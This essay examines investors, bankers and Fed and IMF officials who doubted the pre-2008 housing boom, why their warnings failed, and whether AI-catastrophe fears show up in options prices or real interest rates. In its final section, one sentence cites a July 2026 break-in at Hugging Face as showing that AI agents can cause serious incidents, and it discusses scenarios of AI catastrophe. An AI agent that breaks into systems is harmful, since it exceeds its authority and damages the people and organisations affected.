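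Michael Burry made his first trades with Deutsche Bank at the beginning of June 2005, while the standard contract was still in draft. In *I Saw a Looming Crisis, Why Not the Fed?* (RealClearMarkets, 2010), he explained that he had spread his swaps over several banks because he suspected that some might be unable or unwilling to pay. That summer he also tried to raise a separate fund for the trade, called Milton's Opus. His own investors were sceptical, and the outside institutions he approached made the bet themselves.

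Burry ended up with swaps on about $1.8 billion of mortgage bonds and $6.6 billion of debt owed by companies he expected the crash to damage, such as the insurer AIG. At a premium of 2%, the mortgage swaps alone would have cost $36 million a year. He had nearly finished buying by February 2006.

The cost of insuring mortgage bonds kept falling through 2006, which reduced the value of Burry's position, even though the median house price had fallen since August 2005 and borrowers with new subprime loans were defaulting early at a record rate. Burry also disputed the values his banks assigned to his position. He had an obvious motive to blame them, but he was not the only investor to complain. Kyle Bass, who also bet against mortgages, told the FCIC (2010) that Bear Stearns would never admit that prices were going down, though he found Goldman Sachs, one of Burry's main targets, more balanced.

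Many of Burry's clients demanded their money back, and some threatened to sue. He moved the mortgage swaps into a *side pocket*, a separate part of the fund that clients could not withdraw from. He cut salaries, laid off staff and considered closing the fund in December 2006. To keep it open, he sold swaps on billions of dollars of company debt, many of them for less than a tenth of a cent per dollar insured. Burry believed these sales cost the fund billions in later profits. Shleifer and Vishny described this kind of forced selling, though Burry could choose which half of his bet to give up.

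The mortgage swaps began to pay in 2007 and rose sharply in value from late June. Burry attributed the timing partly to Goldman. He said the bank had been moving to his side of the trade since December and had wanted low prices only while it was still buying. Once Goldman owned the same bet, it had a reason to mark the swaps higher. Senator Carl Levin later released emails in which a Goldman executive proposed driving down the prices of such swaps. Hedge Fund Alpha puts the profit for Burry's investors at about $700 million.

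Burry's clients nearly ended the trade, and the marks on his positions helped turn them against him. He kept the trade going by using a side pocket to lock in their money. He had got the timing of the crisis about right, but without the side pocket he might still have had to sell six months too early.

### John Paulson's willing investors

Paulson proposed much the same bet a year later and had far less trouble with his clients. He had run a hedge fund firm since 1994 and specialised in company mergers and bankruptcies. In an interview with NYU Stern, he said his firm had searched for overpriced debt and settled on the lower tranches of subprime bonds. These tranches would take early losses on some of the worst mortgages ever made, yet they yielded about the same as US government debt.

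Paulson made part of his bet through new funds. Opalesque's *More on Paulson's 'killer month'* (2007) reported that he told his investors he had opened them on 1 July 2006 for those who wanted "a more concentrated position". People who joined knew that the fund would pay premiums until the housing market fell. A loss in the first few months was part of the plan, so it gave them little reason to change their view of Paulson's ability. Burry's clients, by contrast, had given their money to a man who picked shares, and he had told them little about what he was doing with it.

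The new fund lost money at first, and Paulson added to the bet. By the end of 2006 it was up about 20%, according to MoneyWeek's *The Wall Street investor who shorted subprime*. It gained about 67% in February 2007. Strasburg (2007), in *Paulson Credit Fund Rises Fivefold on Subprime Bets*, put its size at $4.5 billion that September, and it finished the year up 590%. Paulson cut his exposure to subprime loans by 86% during 2007 to secure most of the gains, according to GlobalCapital's *Hedge Fund Cuts Subprime Exposure Following Profits*.

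Paulson's main constraint was capital, because he needed investors who would pay for this bet and nothing else. He raised that capital through purpose-built funds, but he also benefited from starting late. When he opened the funds, house prices had already stopped rising and the ABX index existed. His investors waited about seven months for a large gain, while Burry's had waited about two years.

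### Greg Lippmann inside Deutsche Bank

Lippmann, who ran Deutsche Bank's trading in CDOs and similar securities, answered to bosses rather than to outside clients who could leave him. The Senate report *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* covers his case in detail, though much of that account comes from his own testimony.

His evidence came from Eugene Xu, an analyst at the bank. The default rate on subprime mortgages was 7% in places where house prices had risen by 13%, and 28% where they had risen by only 4%. So slower price growth was enough for many borrowers to default, even if prices didn't fall.

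In the autumn of 2005 Lippmann asked to bet against $1 billion of mortgage bonds. He estimated that the payout could be eight times the cost. His superiors thought the bonds would gain value, but in November they reluctantly agreed. During 2006 the position grew to $2 billion. An executive told Lippmann to find a way to pay the premiums, and senior managers wanted him to show that other investors would make the same bet.

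He spent much of the year persuading hedge funds to bet against US housing, and the bank earned fees each time it arranged a swap for them. In January 2007, three executives challenged him at a hotel in Lisbon because his own position had cost $20 million in premiums the previous year. He replied that his clients' bets had brought in $200 million, and the executives let him keep the position.

The fees solved Lippmann's problem with the carry cost but did not persuade the bank's executives. About a dozen of them met in London around the beginning of March 2007 to discuss the falling ABX. Lippmann's bet stood at $4 billion to $5 billion, while the bank's mortgage department held $102 billion of mortgage securities and CDOs at face value. Only Lippmann argued for a larger bet against the market, and the executives left every position unchanged. When Deutsche Bank started selling its mortgage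 holdings that summer, it struggled to find buyers. Lippmann's $5 billion position made about $1.5 billion, but the bank still lost $4.5 billion on its mortgage investments in 2007.

Lippmann's failure to convince the executives is little evidence that his case was weak, because they had a lot to lose by agreeing with him. Each new CDO earned the bank $5 million to $10 million, and whole departments existed to make them. Lippmann wrote in March 2007 that his opponents had to deny the danger because many people would lose their jobs if he was right. He also asked a client not to forward his emails, because he worried that the people selling new CDOs would blame him for ruining their business.

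Deutsche Bank employed a dissenter whose view was well founded, paid for his bet and profited from it without changing its policy. Other institutions may have had similar dissenters. Burry later said that nearly every large institution that failed or came close to failing had somebody at least as farsighted as he was, but never in the top job.

### How Howie Hubler lost $9 billion on a correct forecast

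Hubler's trading desk at Morgan Stanley also bet against low-rated mortgage bonds. To pay the premiums, it sold protection on bonds that seemed much safer. Colm Kelleher, the bank's finance chief, gave the figures in *More subprime writedowns at Morgan Stanley*. The desk bet against $2 billion of low-rated bonds and took on the risk of $14 billion of AAA-rated CDO tranches, whose income covered the cost. If the first bet cost 2% a year, or $40 million, the desk needed to earn just under 0.3% a year on the $14 billion to cover it.

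But those CDOs consisted of BBB mortgage bonds, the same kind that the desk expected to fail. To illustrate how the trade worked, suppose that an AAA tranche loses nothing until 40% of the bonds beneath it have failed, that a failed bond is worth nothing, and that the bonds Hubler bet against fail at the same rate as the others.

| Share of BBB bonds that fail | Gain on the $2 billion bet | Loss on the $14 billion of AAA tranches | Result |
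|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $0.4 billion | 0 | $0.4 billion gain |
| 40% | $0.8 billion | 0 | $0.8 billion gain |
| 60% | $1.2 billion | $4.7 billion | $3.5 billion loss |
| 80% | $1.6 billion | $9.3 billion | $7.7 billion loss |
| 100% | $2.0 billion | $14.0 billion | $12.0 billion loss |

The trade makes money in a housing downturn, but a severe enough downturn causes huge losses. In this example, it starts losing money once about 44% of the bonds fail. Hubler was right that the weakest bonds would fail, but he badly underestimated how many would fail together.

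Michael Lewis said that a Morgan Stanley trader had lost more than any other single trader in Wall Street history, Time (2012) reported. In October 2008 the bank needed $9 billion from the Japanese bank Mitsubishi UFJ to survive. Morgan Stanley also owned FrontPoint Partners, where Eisman worked, and FrontPoint made around $1.5 billion from betting against mortgages, according to Euromoney. The bank had people betting both for and against mortgages, and the side that was wrong was much bigger.

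The cost of holding a bet against housing constrained Hubler, as it did Lippmann. Lippmann paid it with fees that the bank would keep however bad the crash became. Hubler offset it by taking on a larger bet that the crash would stay small. Someone who depends on the people he is warning about to fund his warning runs a similar risk, because their support may fail just when the warning comes true.

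### Whether the bets slowed the lending

More investors made this bet than the few who became famous. Lippmann told the FCIC that he had helped 50 to 100 hedge funds bet against mortgages, according to Naked Capitalism's *FCIC Report Misses Central Issue* (2011). The Senate's *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* records that Goldman Sachs's mortgage department was mostly pessimistic by mid-2006. If so many informed people were betting against the bonds, their demand should have raised the price of protection against default, and lenders should have noticed.

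For most of 2006, the price of protection fell instead. The seller of a swap receives a steady premium, much like the interest on a mortgage bond. Banks collected these premiums in *synthetic* CDOs, which held swaps in place of bonds, and sold tranches of them to investors who wanted the income. Bets against housing thus supplied the swaps for new securities that investors confident in housing could buy. Because banks could write any number of swaps on one bond, investors' combined losses could be many times what the bond was worth.

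Figures in the Senate report *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* show that total CDO sales were still growing after the standard mortgage swap appeared in June 2005.

| Year | CDOs issued |
|---|---|
| 2004 | $158 billion |
| 2005 | $251 billion |
| 2006 | $521 billion |
| 2007 | $482 billion |
| 2008 | $62 billion |

The swaps helped keep the market going after its usual backers began to leave. Lippmann spent about 200 hours trying to persuade AIG to bet against mortgages. AIG refused, but in March 2006 it stopped insuring new CDOs that contained mortgages, partly because of what he and others had told it. This was a success, since AIG had been one of the market's most important backers, but the market continued without it. The FCIC found that the banks that made CDOs began keeping more of the risk themselves, and that other CDOs bought the tranches nobody else wanted. The share of riskier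 CDO tranches bought by CDOs rose from 36% in 2004 to 67% in 2007.

Refusing to take part also had little effect. The investment firm PIMCO, which ran one of the largest CDO businesses in the country, announced that it would manage no new ones, partly because the loans were getting worse. New managers kept entering the business. An executive at a competitor called leaving a profitable deal for moral reasons "a cop-out". Two of the competitor's eight mortgage CDOs later missed interest payments, and rating agencies cut the other six to junk.

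Naked Capitalism goes further and argues that the demand for bets against bad loans gave banks a reason to produce more of them. This is less convincing for an investor like Burry, because a swap on an existing bond doesn't fund a new mortgage, although it does expose another investor to losses on the existing ones. The argument is stronger for funds such as Magnetar Capital, which bought the lowest tranche of new CDOs and bet against tranches above it. A bank could sell a CDO much more easily once it had a buyer for the lowest tranche. An FCIC survey found that hedge funds that were also betting against other tranches bought more than half of the lowest tranches issued in the second half of 2006.

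Some investors who bet against housing also helped choose the bonds behind the securities that others bought. Paulson's firm played a large part in selecting the bonds behind a Goldman Sachs CDO called Abacus, and Goldman's marketing did not mention it. Goldman paid a record fine in 2010 and admitted that the omission had been a mistake. Ira Wagner, who ran the CDO business at Bear Stearns, had turned the deal down because he thought it encouraged Paulson to pick the worst bonds. Paulson replied that every synthetic CDO has someone betting against it. That is true, but buyers would surely have wanted to know that he had helped select the bonds.

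The FCIC reported that the losses fell most heavily on banks such as Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and UBS and on insurers such as AIG. Burry said that Merrill's exposure to subprime loans grew from a few billion dollars to more than $50 billion in 2006 alone. By then he had stopped buying mortgage swaps, and hardly anyone had listened to his argument.

### Whether the bets brought prices down

By contrast, Fostel and Geanakoplos argue that cutting mortgages into tranches pushed prices up, and that the arrival of swaps then helped bring them down.

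In the model, investors disagree about an asset that pays 1 if things go well and less if they go badly. Each investor starts with one unit of cash and one of the asset. In this example, the bad payoff is 0.2, and investors' beliefs range from certainty of the bad outcome to certainty of the good one. The middle investor sees a 75% chance of the good outcome and so values the asset at 0.80. Solving the model with these numbers gives three prices.

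| What investors can trade | Price of the asset |
|---|---|
| The whole asset only | 0.83 |
| Tranches that pay only in the good case or only in the bad one | 1.00 |
| These tranches, and also swaps that sellers back with cash | 0.64 |

Tranches raise an asset's price because investors with different expectations can each buy the piece they value most. Optimists buy the piece that pays in good times, and pessimists, who would have sold the whole asset, buy the piece that pays in bad times. Together, the pieces sell for almost as much as the asset could ever pay. Swaps lower the price because an optimist can sell protection, with her cash as security, and profit from good times without buying the asset. Her money leaves the market for the asset, and pessimists can bet against it directly.

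Fostel and Geanakoplos then introduce the inventions one by one, in their historical order, with slightly bad news throughout. Prices rise through the first stages and collapse when swaps appear. If swaps had arrived at the same time as tranches, prices would never have climbed so high and the crash would have been milder. On this account, the bets against housing came too late. By the second quarter of 2006, the half of subprime and similar borrowers who put down the least made down payments averaging only 2.7% of the price, compared with about 14% in 2000. Even a small fall in prices would leave them owing more than their homes were worth.

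The timing fits the theory only loosely. Standard swaps existed from mid-2005, but the cost of protection fell for much of 2006, and the ABX drop that the FCIC describes as early evidence of the crisis came that November. Defaults were rising anyway and could have brought prices down without any swaps. Cause and effect may also be reversed, because Fostel and Geanakoplos themselves note that swaps seem to appear in a market only after people recognise a serious risk of default.

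Their model also has no true value for the price to return to. Its investors disagree about what the asset is worth, and with swaps the price falls well below the middle investor's valuation. So even if swaps did push prices down in 2007, they may not have pushed them to the right level.

The two accounts can both be true, since swaps could have enlarged the losses in 2006 and helped to reveal them in 2007. But a correction would have been most valuable before lenders made the loans, and the bets did not bring one about in time. The rating agency Moody's handled more than 100 CDO deals a quarter until the middle of 2007. That number fell to 40 in the third quarter and eight in the fourth, after the agencies had started to cut the ratings of mortgage securities en masse. Investors who relied on ratings had been able to ignore a falling index much more easily than they could ignore a downgrade.

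### What the winners did next

If these investors were unusually good at foreseeing disasters, their later predictions should show it. Levmore (2026) argues in *Capital Markets and Oracles* that people find it hard to tell a skilled forecaster from a lucky one without many predictions. They must also be sure that the forecaster hasn't made different predictions to different audiences, which would guarantee that some came true.

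Paulson's reputation suffered within four years. In 2011 he lost money on the Chinese timber company Sino-Forest and on Bank of America and Citigroup, two banks damaged by the crisis. Fortune (2011) pointed out that his other funds, about half of his $37 billion business, were slightly up. His record looks like that of a capable investor with good and bad years.

Burry made many more public predictions, and The Irish Times' *AI bubble?* (2025) lists several that failed. In 2019 he compared the boom in index funds to a bubble and warned of a crash. In 2021 he saw "the greatest speculative bubble of all time in all things". In 2022 he suggested that the S&P 500, the main index of large US companies, could fall below 1,900 within a few years. It never went below about 3,500, and by late 2025 it was near 7,000. In November 2022 he predicted an "extended multiyear recession", according to a Fortune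 headline, but none had begun three years later. In February 2023 he sent his followers a one-word message, "Sell."

Burry has had successes too. The Irish Times credits him with betting against technology shares when the internet bubble burst and with spotting the frenzy over the retailer GameStop in 2021. He also changes his mind, having invested in housebuilders before he turned against housing. In December 2025 he held large stakes in Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two mortgage companies he had once bet against, according to Bloomberg's *Famed Bear Michael Burry Is Bullish on Fannie and Freddie* (2025). By then he was warning about shares in AI companies.

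The missed calls are good evidence against trusting every prediction Burry makes. They are much weaker evidence against his 2005 view of housing, which he based on the terms of particular loans and the dates when their payments would jump. Other people could check that reasoning at the time, which they could not do with his one-word warning, "Sell." Lippmann and Paulson reached similar conclusions about housing from their own research.

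Frequent wrong predictions also matter less for someone who buys cheap insurance than for someone who gives general advice. Lippmann estimated that his own bet would pay eight times its cost if it succeeded. At those odds, an investor could lose four times out of five and still come out ahead. But people who sold all their shares each time Burry predicted a crash had no such payout to offset his wrong predictions, and would have missed most of the gains of the following years.

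## The officials and economists who warned about housing credit

Burry and Paulson could back their view with money. Some economists and officials with related worries about housing credit had only arguments, but they could make them directly to the people who wrote the rules. They paid no premiums while they waited and had no clients who could withdraw money. If doubts about housing had so little effect mainly because money and patience were short, these economists and officials should have had more success than the traders.

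### Rajan at Jackson Hole

Central bankers and economists meet every August at Jackson Hole, Wyoming. In 2005 they looked back on the career of Alan Greenspan, who was about to retire after 18 years as head of the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank. Raghuram Rajan, chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), asked at the meeting whether the financial changes of those years had made the world riskier.

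Rajan (2005), in *The Greenspan Era*, began with pay. Bank managers in the 1950s and 1960s were cautious because they earned largely fixed salaries and knew that bad lending might lead nervous depositors to withdraw their money. By 2005 fund managers had taken over much of the investing, and they earned more as their funds grew. He showed that US mutual funds attracted a lot of new money after a good year but lost much less after a bad one. Their managers therefore had more to gain from a big profit than to lose from a big loss.

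Such a manager is tempted to take *tail risks*, which seldom materialise but cause severe losses when they do. Rajan's example was a guarantee against a borrower's default. Suppose a fund with $100 million guarantees $100 million of debt for a premium of 2% a year, and each year there is a 4% chance that the debt becomes worthless. On average the guarantee loses $2 million a year. But about 82% of managers who tried this would go five years without a default, and would show extra profit with no visible risk. That same summer, Burry was buying guarantees like this on mortgage bonds from sellers who took on the tail risk.

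A manager can also copy other managers, which ensures that he never does much worse than they do. Rajan thought that copying and hidden risk-taking reinforce each other in a boom, because managers take hidden risks more readily when they know their rivals are taking them too. Clients can do little to punish a manager who suffers heavy losses by copying his rivals, since he can blame the general crash and find a job at another fund.

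Rajan doubted that banks would steady the market. They could sell most of the mortgages they made, which encouraged them to make more, and they typically kept the slice that took the first losses. They also depended more than before on being able to trade, so they might have no money to lend if markets froze.

His remedies were modest. He suggested that regulators could watch hedge funds as well as banks, and could require top managers to keep perhaps 10% of their pay in the funds they ran until a year after they left. He also hedged his warning, describing financial markets as extremely healthy and saying the chance of a "catastrophic meltdown" might have risen but was still small. He mentioned house prices in one sentence near the end and did not mention subprime loans.

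Fed governor Donald Kohn (2005) gave the prepared reply, *Comments on Raghuram G. Rajan's Paper*. He defended what he called the Greenspan doctrine, which held that private firms generally protect themselves well and that regulation can weaken their efforts. He argued that new instruments moved risk to investors who were willing to bear it, so some of them might lose more without endangering the economy. As evidence, he cited the period from 2001 to 2003, when lenders kept lending even though share prices fell and defaults rose unusually sharply. He added that Japan, the rich country with the worst financial troubles of the previous 15 years, still relied on old-fashioned banks. Kohn also expected fund managers' employers to restrain them, since most were large firms that planned to stay in business for a long time. In the discussion, former US Treasury secretary Lawrence Summers called the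 basic premise of Rajan's paper largely misguided.

Kohn's arguments were serious, and the evidence available in 2005 did not refute them. Rajan had anticipated the point about recent shocks, saying that they had mostly hit share prices and that a shock to credit might do more damage. Nobody could check that until a credit shock came, and a long calm is compatible with both a safe system and one with a hidden tail risk. Kohn's confidence in employers looks weakest in hindsight, because Citigroup and Merrill Lynch had reputations to protect and still took some of the heaviest losses.

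Rajan made his case openly, and fear of speaking out played no part in the exchange. His listeners could have acted on his warning, but they disagreed with him. They were hardly neutral, though, since they had come to honour the man whose policies he was questioning.

### Edward Gramlich and the subprime lenders

Edward Gramlich had more formal power than Rajan. He was one of the Fed's seven governors from 1997 to 2005 and chaired its committee on consumer affairs for most of that time. He worried mainly about borrowers, whom some subprime lenders were steering into loans they could not repay.

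Many of these lenders belonged to a *bank holding company*, a parent company that also owns a bank. The Fed supervised the parent companies, but in January 1998 it formally decided not to check routinely whether their lending companies obeyed consumer protection law, and not to investigate complaints about them, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *The Role of the Federal Reserve in Banking Supervision and Regulation* (2010).

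Around 2000, Gramlich suggested to Greenspan that the Fed send examiners into these companies. He raised the idea privately because he knew Greenspan would dislike it. "He was opposed to it, so I didn't really pursue it," he told The Wall Street Journal, in an article that Naked Capitalism (2007) reproduced. Greenspan did not recall the conversation but confirmed that he had opposed the idea. He said that examinations would take a huge effort and might find little while reducing the supply of subprime loans. He also said that borrowers might trust a lender too much if it advertised itself as Fed-inspected.

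Gramlich knew how to campaign inside the Fed. In the Federal Reserve Board's *Interview with Edward M. Gramlich* (2007), he recalled telling Greenspan that the discount rate, at which the Fed lends to banks in an emergency, made no sense because it was below the ordinary market rate. Greenspan agreed but would not fix it himself. Gramlich lobbied the presidents of the Fed's regional banks, spoke at their dinners and won the change. Economists already agreed with him about the discount rate, but they did not all agree with him about subprime lending. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Credit Expansion* notes that he lacked support on the board for the examinations. But because he raised the idea in a private conversation, any governor who shared his concern had little chance to say so.

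After public hearings in 2000, the Fed's staff proposed a more far-reaching rule, which would have effectively barred all lenders from granting a mortgage without considering whether the borrower could repay. Fed officials rejected it. The Fed's general counsel, Scott Alvarez, later said they feared that a broad rule would stop fair loans as well as abusive ones, and that lenders would easily get around a detailed one.

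The narrower rules the Fed adopted in December 2001 confirmed the fear about detailed rules. Fed economists expected these rules to raise the share of subprime first mortgages with extra legal protection from 9% to as much as 38%. The actual share was about 1%, probably in part because lenders changed their terms to avoid the rules.

Gramlich did achieve some changes. The 2001 rules led almost all banks to stop selling single-premium credit insurance, an add-on he considered predatory lenders' favourite tool. He also helped push through a requirement that lenders report high-priced loans by borrowers' race. In December 2003 about 30 bankers visited him, astonished that the Fed was serious about a rule that had been open for comment for two years.

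It is hard to say how much the examinations would have achieved. Companies with no federal supervisor made 52% of subprime loans in 2005, according to the article in Naked Capitalism, while finance companies affiliated with banks and thrifts (savings banks) made 25%. In August 2007, shortly before he died, Gramlich said that bank affiliates were not the big problem and that senators who blamed everything on the Fed were "off base". He may have understated what examining the affiliates could have achieved. Demyanyk and Loutskina (2015), in *Mortgage Companies and Regulatory Arbitrage*, found that holding companies made riskier loans through their mortgage companies than through their banks, and that the mortgage companies' borrowers had lower incomes and credit scores.

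The staff's rule would have applied to independent lenders too, so rejecting it may have been the more serious mistake. But the Fed had no authority to examine those lenders. Gramlich compared subprime lending to "a city with a murder law, but no cops on the beat", and he acknowledged that supervising every lender would require an act of Congress.

The Fed also demanded evidence that consumer groups could not supply. They brought it many stories about individual borrowers, but Patricia McCoy, a law professor on the Fed's Consumer Advisory Council, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that the Fed dismissed a complaint unless it came with proof of a broad problem that threatened the whole system. By the time anyone could prove that, lenders had already made most of the loans. The Fed began a trial of the examinations in July 2007. In July 2008, a year after the subprime market had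 shut down, it banned lenders from making higher-priced loans without regard to borrowers' ability to repay.

Greenspan had private doubts too. Gramlich remembered him saying in the early 2000s, when the Fed was holding interest rates very low, that the low rates were doing some damage but he did not know what. Gramlich believed the damage was in subprime lending.

### Why the IMF gave so little warning

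The IMF employed Rajan, and one of its main tasks is to warn governments about risks like the ones he described. It largely failed to do so, and its Independent Evaluation Office, which works separately from the Fund's management, investigated why. The office's *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011) covers 2004 to 2007. The evaluators asked whether the Fund had noticed the growing risks and told its members, and did not fault it for failing to predict the date or size of the crisis. They examined its public reports, confidential briefings to its board and reviews of individual countries, and drew on a staff survey and interviews with government officials.

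They found that the Fund's main message had been optimistic throughout. It largely endorsed US and British financial practices. Its report on financial stability mentioned some of the risks that later materialised, but only in general terms and without estimating their size, and its overall outlook was positive. The *World Economic Outlook*, its other flagship publication, left those risks out. After the Asian financial crisis of the late 1990s, the Fund had set up an exercise to identify vulnerable countries. Some board members asked it to include rich countries, but it did not. Even after US house prices began to fall, the Fund expected no wider effect on the financial system, according to VoxEU's *IMF's psychodrama*.

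The evaluators blamed several causes. One was groupthink, in which staff shared the assumption that a major financial crisis in a large, rich economy was unlikely and stopped testing it. Another was intellectual capture, meaning that staff had adopted the outlook of the authorities they were supposed to assess. Internal silos kept economists who studied financial markets apart from those who studied whole economies, and the review process did not connect their findings. The Fund's culture also discouraged contrarian views, and the evaluators recommended new incentives for staff to "speak truth to power". Silos proved hard to remove, and they appear again in the IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *Recurring Issues from a Decade of Evaluation* (2014).

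The IMF Independent Evaluation Office reported that government officials often named William White, of the Bank for International Settlements, and the economist Nouriel Roubini as outsiders whose concerns had typically gone unheeded. One official admitted that "neither we nor the IMF staff exercised imagination".

Testimony collected after a crisis needs some caution, because it is less embarrassing to have kept quiet out of fear than to have noticed nothing. White also sat on the group that advised the evaluators, and he had good reason to think that institutions should have listened to people like him. A bigger difficulty is that groupthink and fear are different explanations. Employees affected by groupthink do not see the danger, whereas frightened employees see it and say nothing. The evaluation found signs of both but does not establish how many employees kept doubts to themselves.

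### When it is safer to be wrong together

David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein's *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990) shows why it can be sensible for someone who sees a danger to keep quiet. In its model of reputational herding, able people tend to see the same signal because they are all picking up something real, while less able people see unrelated noise. Real signals sometimes mislead, so able people can be wrong together. A boss may therefore conclude that two employees who made the same mistake were competent but unlucky, and judge an employee who erred alone more harshly.

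Suppose a boss employs two forecasters, Ann and Ben, and thinks each has a 50% chance of being able. Able forecasters see the same signal, which is right 80% of the time. The others guess at random, independently of anyone else. If the boss assumes both forecasts are honest, the outcome changes his opinion of Ben as follows.

| Outcome | Chance that Ben is able, in the boss's view |
|---|---|
| Both are right | 65% |
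| Only Ben is right | 53% |
| Both are wrong | 46% |
| Only Ben is wrong | 13% |

Ann forecasts first and says that housing is safe. Ben's signal points to a crash, but he has no reason to trust it more than hers, so he thinks a crash is as likely as not. If he warns of a crash, the boss will put the chance that he is an able forecaster at 53% if it happens and 13% if it doesn't, so he can expect an average of 33%. If he agrees with Ann, he can expect about 56%. He would have to be about 88% sure of a crash before warning helped his reputation more than agreeing.

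The result depends on able people making the same mistakes. If their errors were independent, a wrong forecast would leave Ben at 29% whether or not Ann had made the same one, and he would gain nothing by copying her. Scharfstein and Stein also show that herding can persist when the boss realises the second forecaster may be copying.

Harrison Hong, Jeffrey Kubik and Amit Solomon found evidence of such a penalty among analysts who forecast company profits. In *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts* (2000), they reported that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs after inaccurate forecasts. The same was true after bold forecasts, meaning those far from the consensus, even after controlling for accuracy. Inexperienced analysts also stayed closer to the consensus, as expected if they understood the risk. The study does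 not prove that boldness itself caused the job losses, because the bold analysts may have differed from their colleagues in other ways that employers disliked.

A junior economist at the IMF was in much the same position as these analysts, but Rajan and Gramlich were more secure. Rajan was already a prominent professor. Gramlich had a long academic career behind him, and Greenspan could not dismiss him from his post. Their security may help explain why they spoke up, but they still did not win the argument.

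### What mortgage insiders did with their own money

People in the mortgage business who privately expected a housing crash could have sold a house or put off buying a bigger one without telling anyone at work. In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (2014), Ing-Haw Cheng, Sahil Raina and Wei Xiong looked for signs of this in the home purchases and sales of 400 mid-level managers whose firms turned mortgages into bonds. They compared these transactions with those of lawyers and of analysts who covered other industries.

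On average, the managers showed no special caution between 2004 and 2006, and some groups of them added to their housing more aggressively than the comparison groups. They were risking their own money, so they had no boss to impress by following the crowd. The simplest explanation is that most of them believed in the boom.

People don't choose a house only as an investment, so a manager with children at a local school might have stayed put despite some doubts. An average can also hide a few people who sold in time. But strong, widespread doubts should have shown up in the comparison. The study does not show where the managers' belief came from. Their salaries depended on mortgages, and people may find it easier to believe in a product when their living depends on it. Lippmann thought this was true of his opponents at Deutsche Bank.

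Shared false belief best explains why many people in the business gave no warning, since they saw nothing to warn about. Reputational herding explains why others kept their doubts to themselves and why fund managers bought what their rivals were buying. It probably applied to some IMF staff as well. Protection from dismissal, which has since become an issue at AI companies, can encourage people to voice their doubts, but it cannot help where nobody has any.

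Neither account is a very good fit for the Fed's refusal to examine subprime lenders. Gramlich was free to propose the examinations to Greenspan, and he did. Greenspan turned him down because he gave more weight than Gramlich did to the supply of credit, and less to the harm that bad loans were doing. Gramlich would have needed a majority of the board to overrule him.

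## Betting on AI catastrophe in financial markets

Unlike Edward Gramlich at the Fed, investors who expect an AI catastrophe can act without anyone's agreement, by betting on it. Yet few people who fear AI seem to have done so. Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, suspects that they don't really believe their own warnings.

### Cowen's challenge

In Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (August 2026), Cowen restated an old challenge for people worried about AI catastrophe to buy far out-of-the-money put options. A *put option* gives its owner the right to sell shares at a fixed price until a set date, and it is far *out of the money* when that price is well below today's. Suppose a share index stands at 100 and a one-year option to sell it at 60 costs 1. The option expires worthless unless the index falls below 60, but it pays 20 times its cost if the index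 crashes to 40.

Cowen suggests spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options and keeping the rest of one's savings in investments that gain when markets rise. If no crash comes, the buyer has paid for insurance she didn't need. He thinks many of the bad AI scenarios, perhaps almost all, include a period of great alarm when she could sell the puts at a profit, well before everyone died. He judges what people really believe by their short positions, explicit or implicit, rather than by their shares in AI companies, which can earn a normal return even if the owner is completely wrong.

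Cowen was answering the journalist Tom Chivers, who expects AI to boost the economy enormously but sees some risk that it kills everyone. Chivers thought that betting against the market would lose money if the economy boomed and be pointless if everyone died. Cowen's reply works well for a boom, since a few puts cost little compared with what the rest of a portfolio would gain, but less well for sudden extinction.

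A put that pays 20 times its premium breaks even on average if the yearly chance of a crash in which its owner can collect is 5%. An investor might expect a 3% chance each year of sudden catastrophe and a 1% chance of a crash she could collect from. She believes there is about a one-in-three chance of disaster within ten years, but the put pays her only in the second case, so she loses an average of 80% of the premium (she gets back 0.01 × 20, or 20 cents per dollar). If she spent $10,000 a year on these puts for ten years, she would have more than a 90% chance of never collecting. Even if she accepted Cowen's view and expected the whole 4% to come with warning, she would lose 20% on average.

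A put that loses money on average can still be worth buying, just as fire insurance is, because a dollar is worth more to someone whose house has burned down. If this investor expected to lose her job in the crash, and each dollar would then be worth five times as much to her, the put would break even at a 1% chance of a crash, and she could reasonably buy it or not.

A refusal to buy put options doesn't reliably show whether someone expects an AI catastrophe, because a person who expects one may refuse, as would a person who thinks AI is harmless. The refusal is better evidence against a narrower belief, that AI will probably cause a market crash soon and leave people time to collect on their puts.

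A boom before the catastrophe would make the bet harder. If the index rose from 100 to 250 and then lost half its value, it would stand at 125, and the right to sell at 60 would still be worthless. The investor would have to keep buying new puts at higher strike prices as the index rose, and replace them as they expired, since most options last no more than a few years. If the puts paid 20 times the annual premium, 20 years of premiums would use up the entire gain, even if the crash was certain to come eventually. Michael Burry also had to keep paying premiums in 2006, but he knew roughly when mortgage payments would jump, while investors betting on an AI catastrophe have no such date.

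Cowen's best point is that warnings are likely. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 showed that AI agents can cause serious incidents far short of catastrophe, and worse ones might well frighten investors. But a put pays only if share prices fall. Some worried people expect AI companies to make enormous profits while racing each other into danger, so prices could keep rising until it was too late to collect.

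### Reading AI forecasts from interest rates

A better indicator would be a price that moves in the same direction whether AI makes people rich or kills them. In January 2023 Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish proposed the *real interest rate*, which is the interest rate after subtracting inflation. A simple version of their argument uses this formula:

r = ρ + h + γg

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ measures people's impatience to spend now, h is the yearly chance of human extinction and g is the expected growth of consumption. The weight γ measures how strongly people want to even out their spending between rich and poor years. Chow and colleagues include h in ρ, but separating them makes the effect of extinction risk easier to see.

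People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save today and more reason to borrow, so interest rates rise until enough people are willing to lend. If ρ is 1%, γ is 1, growth is 2% and nobody expects extinction, the real rate is 3%. If everyone knew growth would be 30% a year, the real rate would be 31%. Chow and colleagues use 30% growth as their benchmark for safe *transformative AI*, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

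Extinction risk also discourages saving. Someone who lends $100 for a year and sees a 5% chance that nobody will be alive to repay or spend it wants about 5 percentage points more in interest. With growth of 2%, the real rate would then be 8%.

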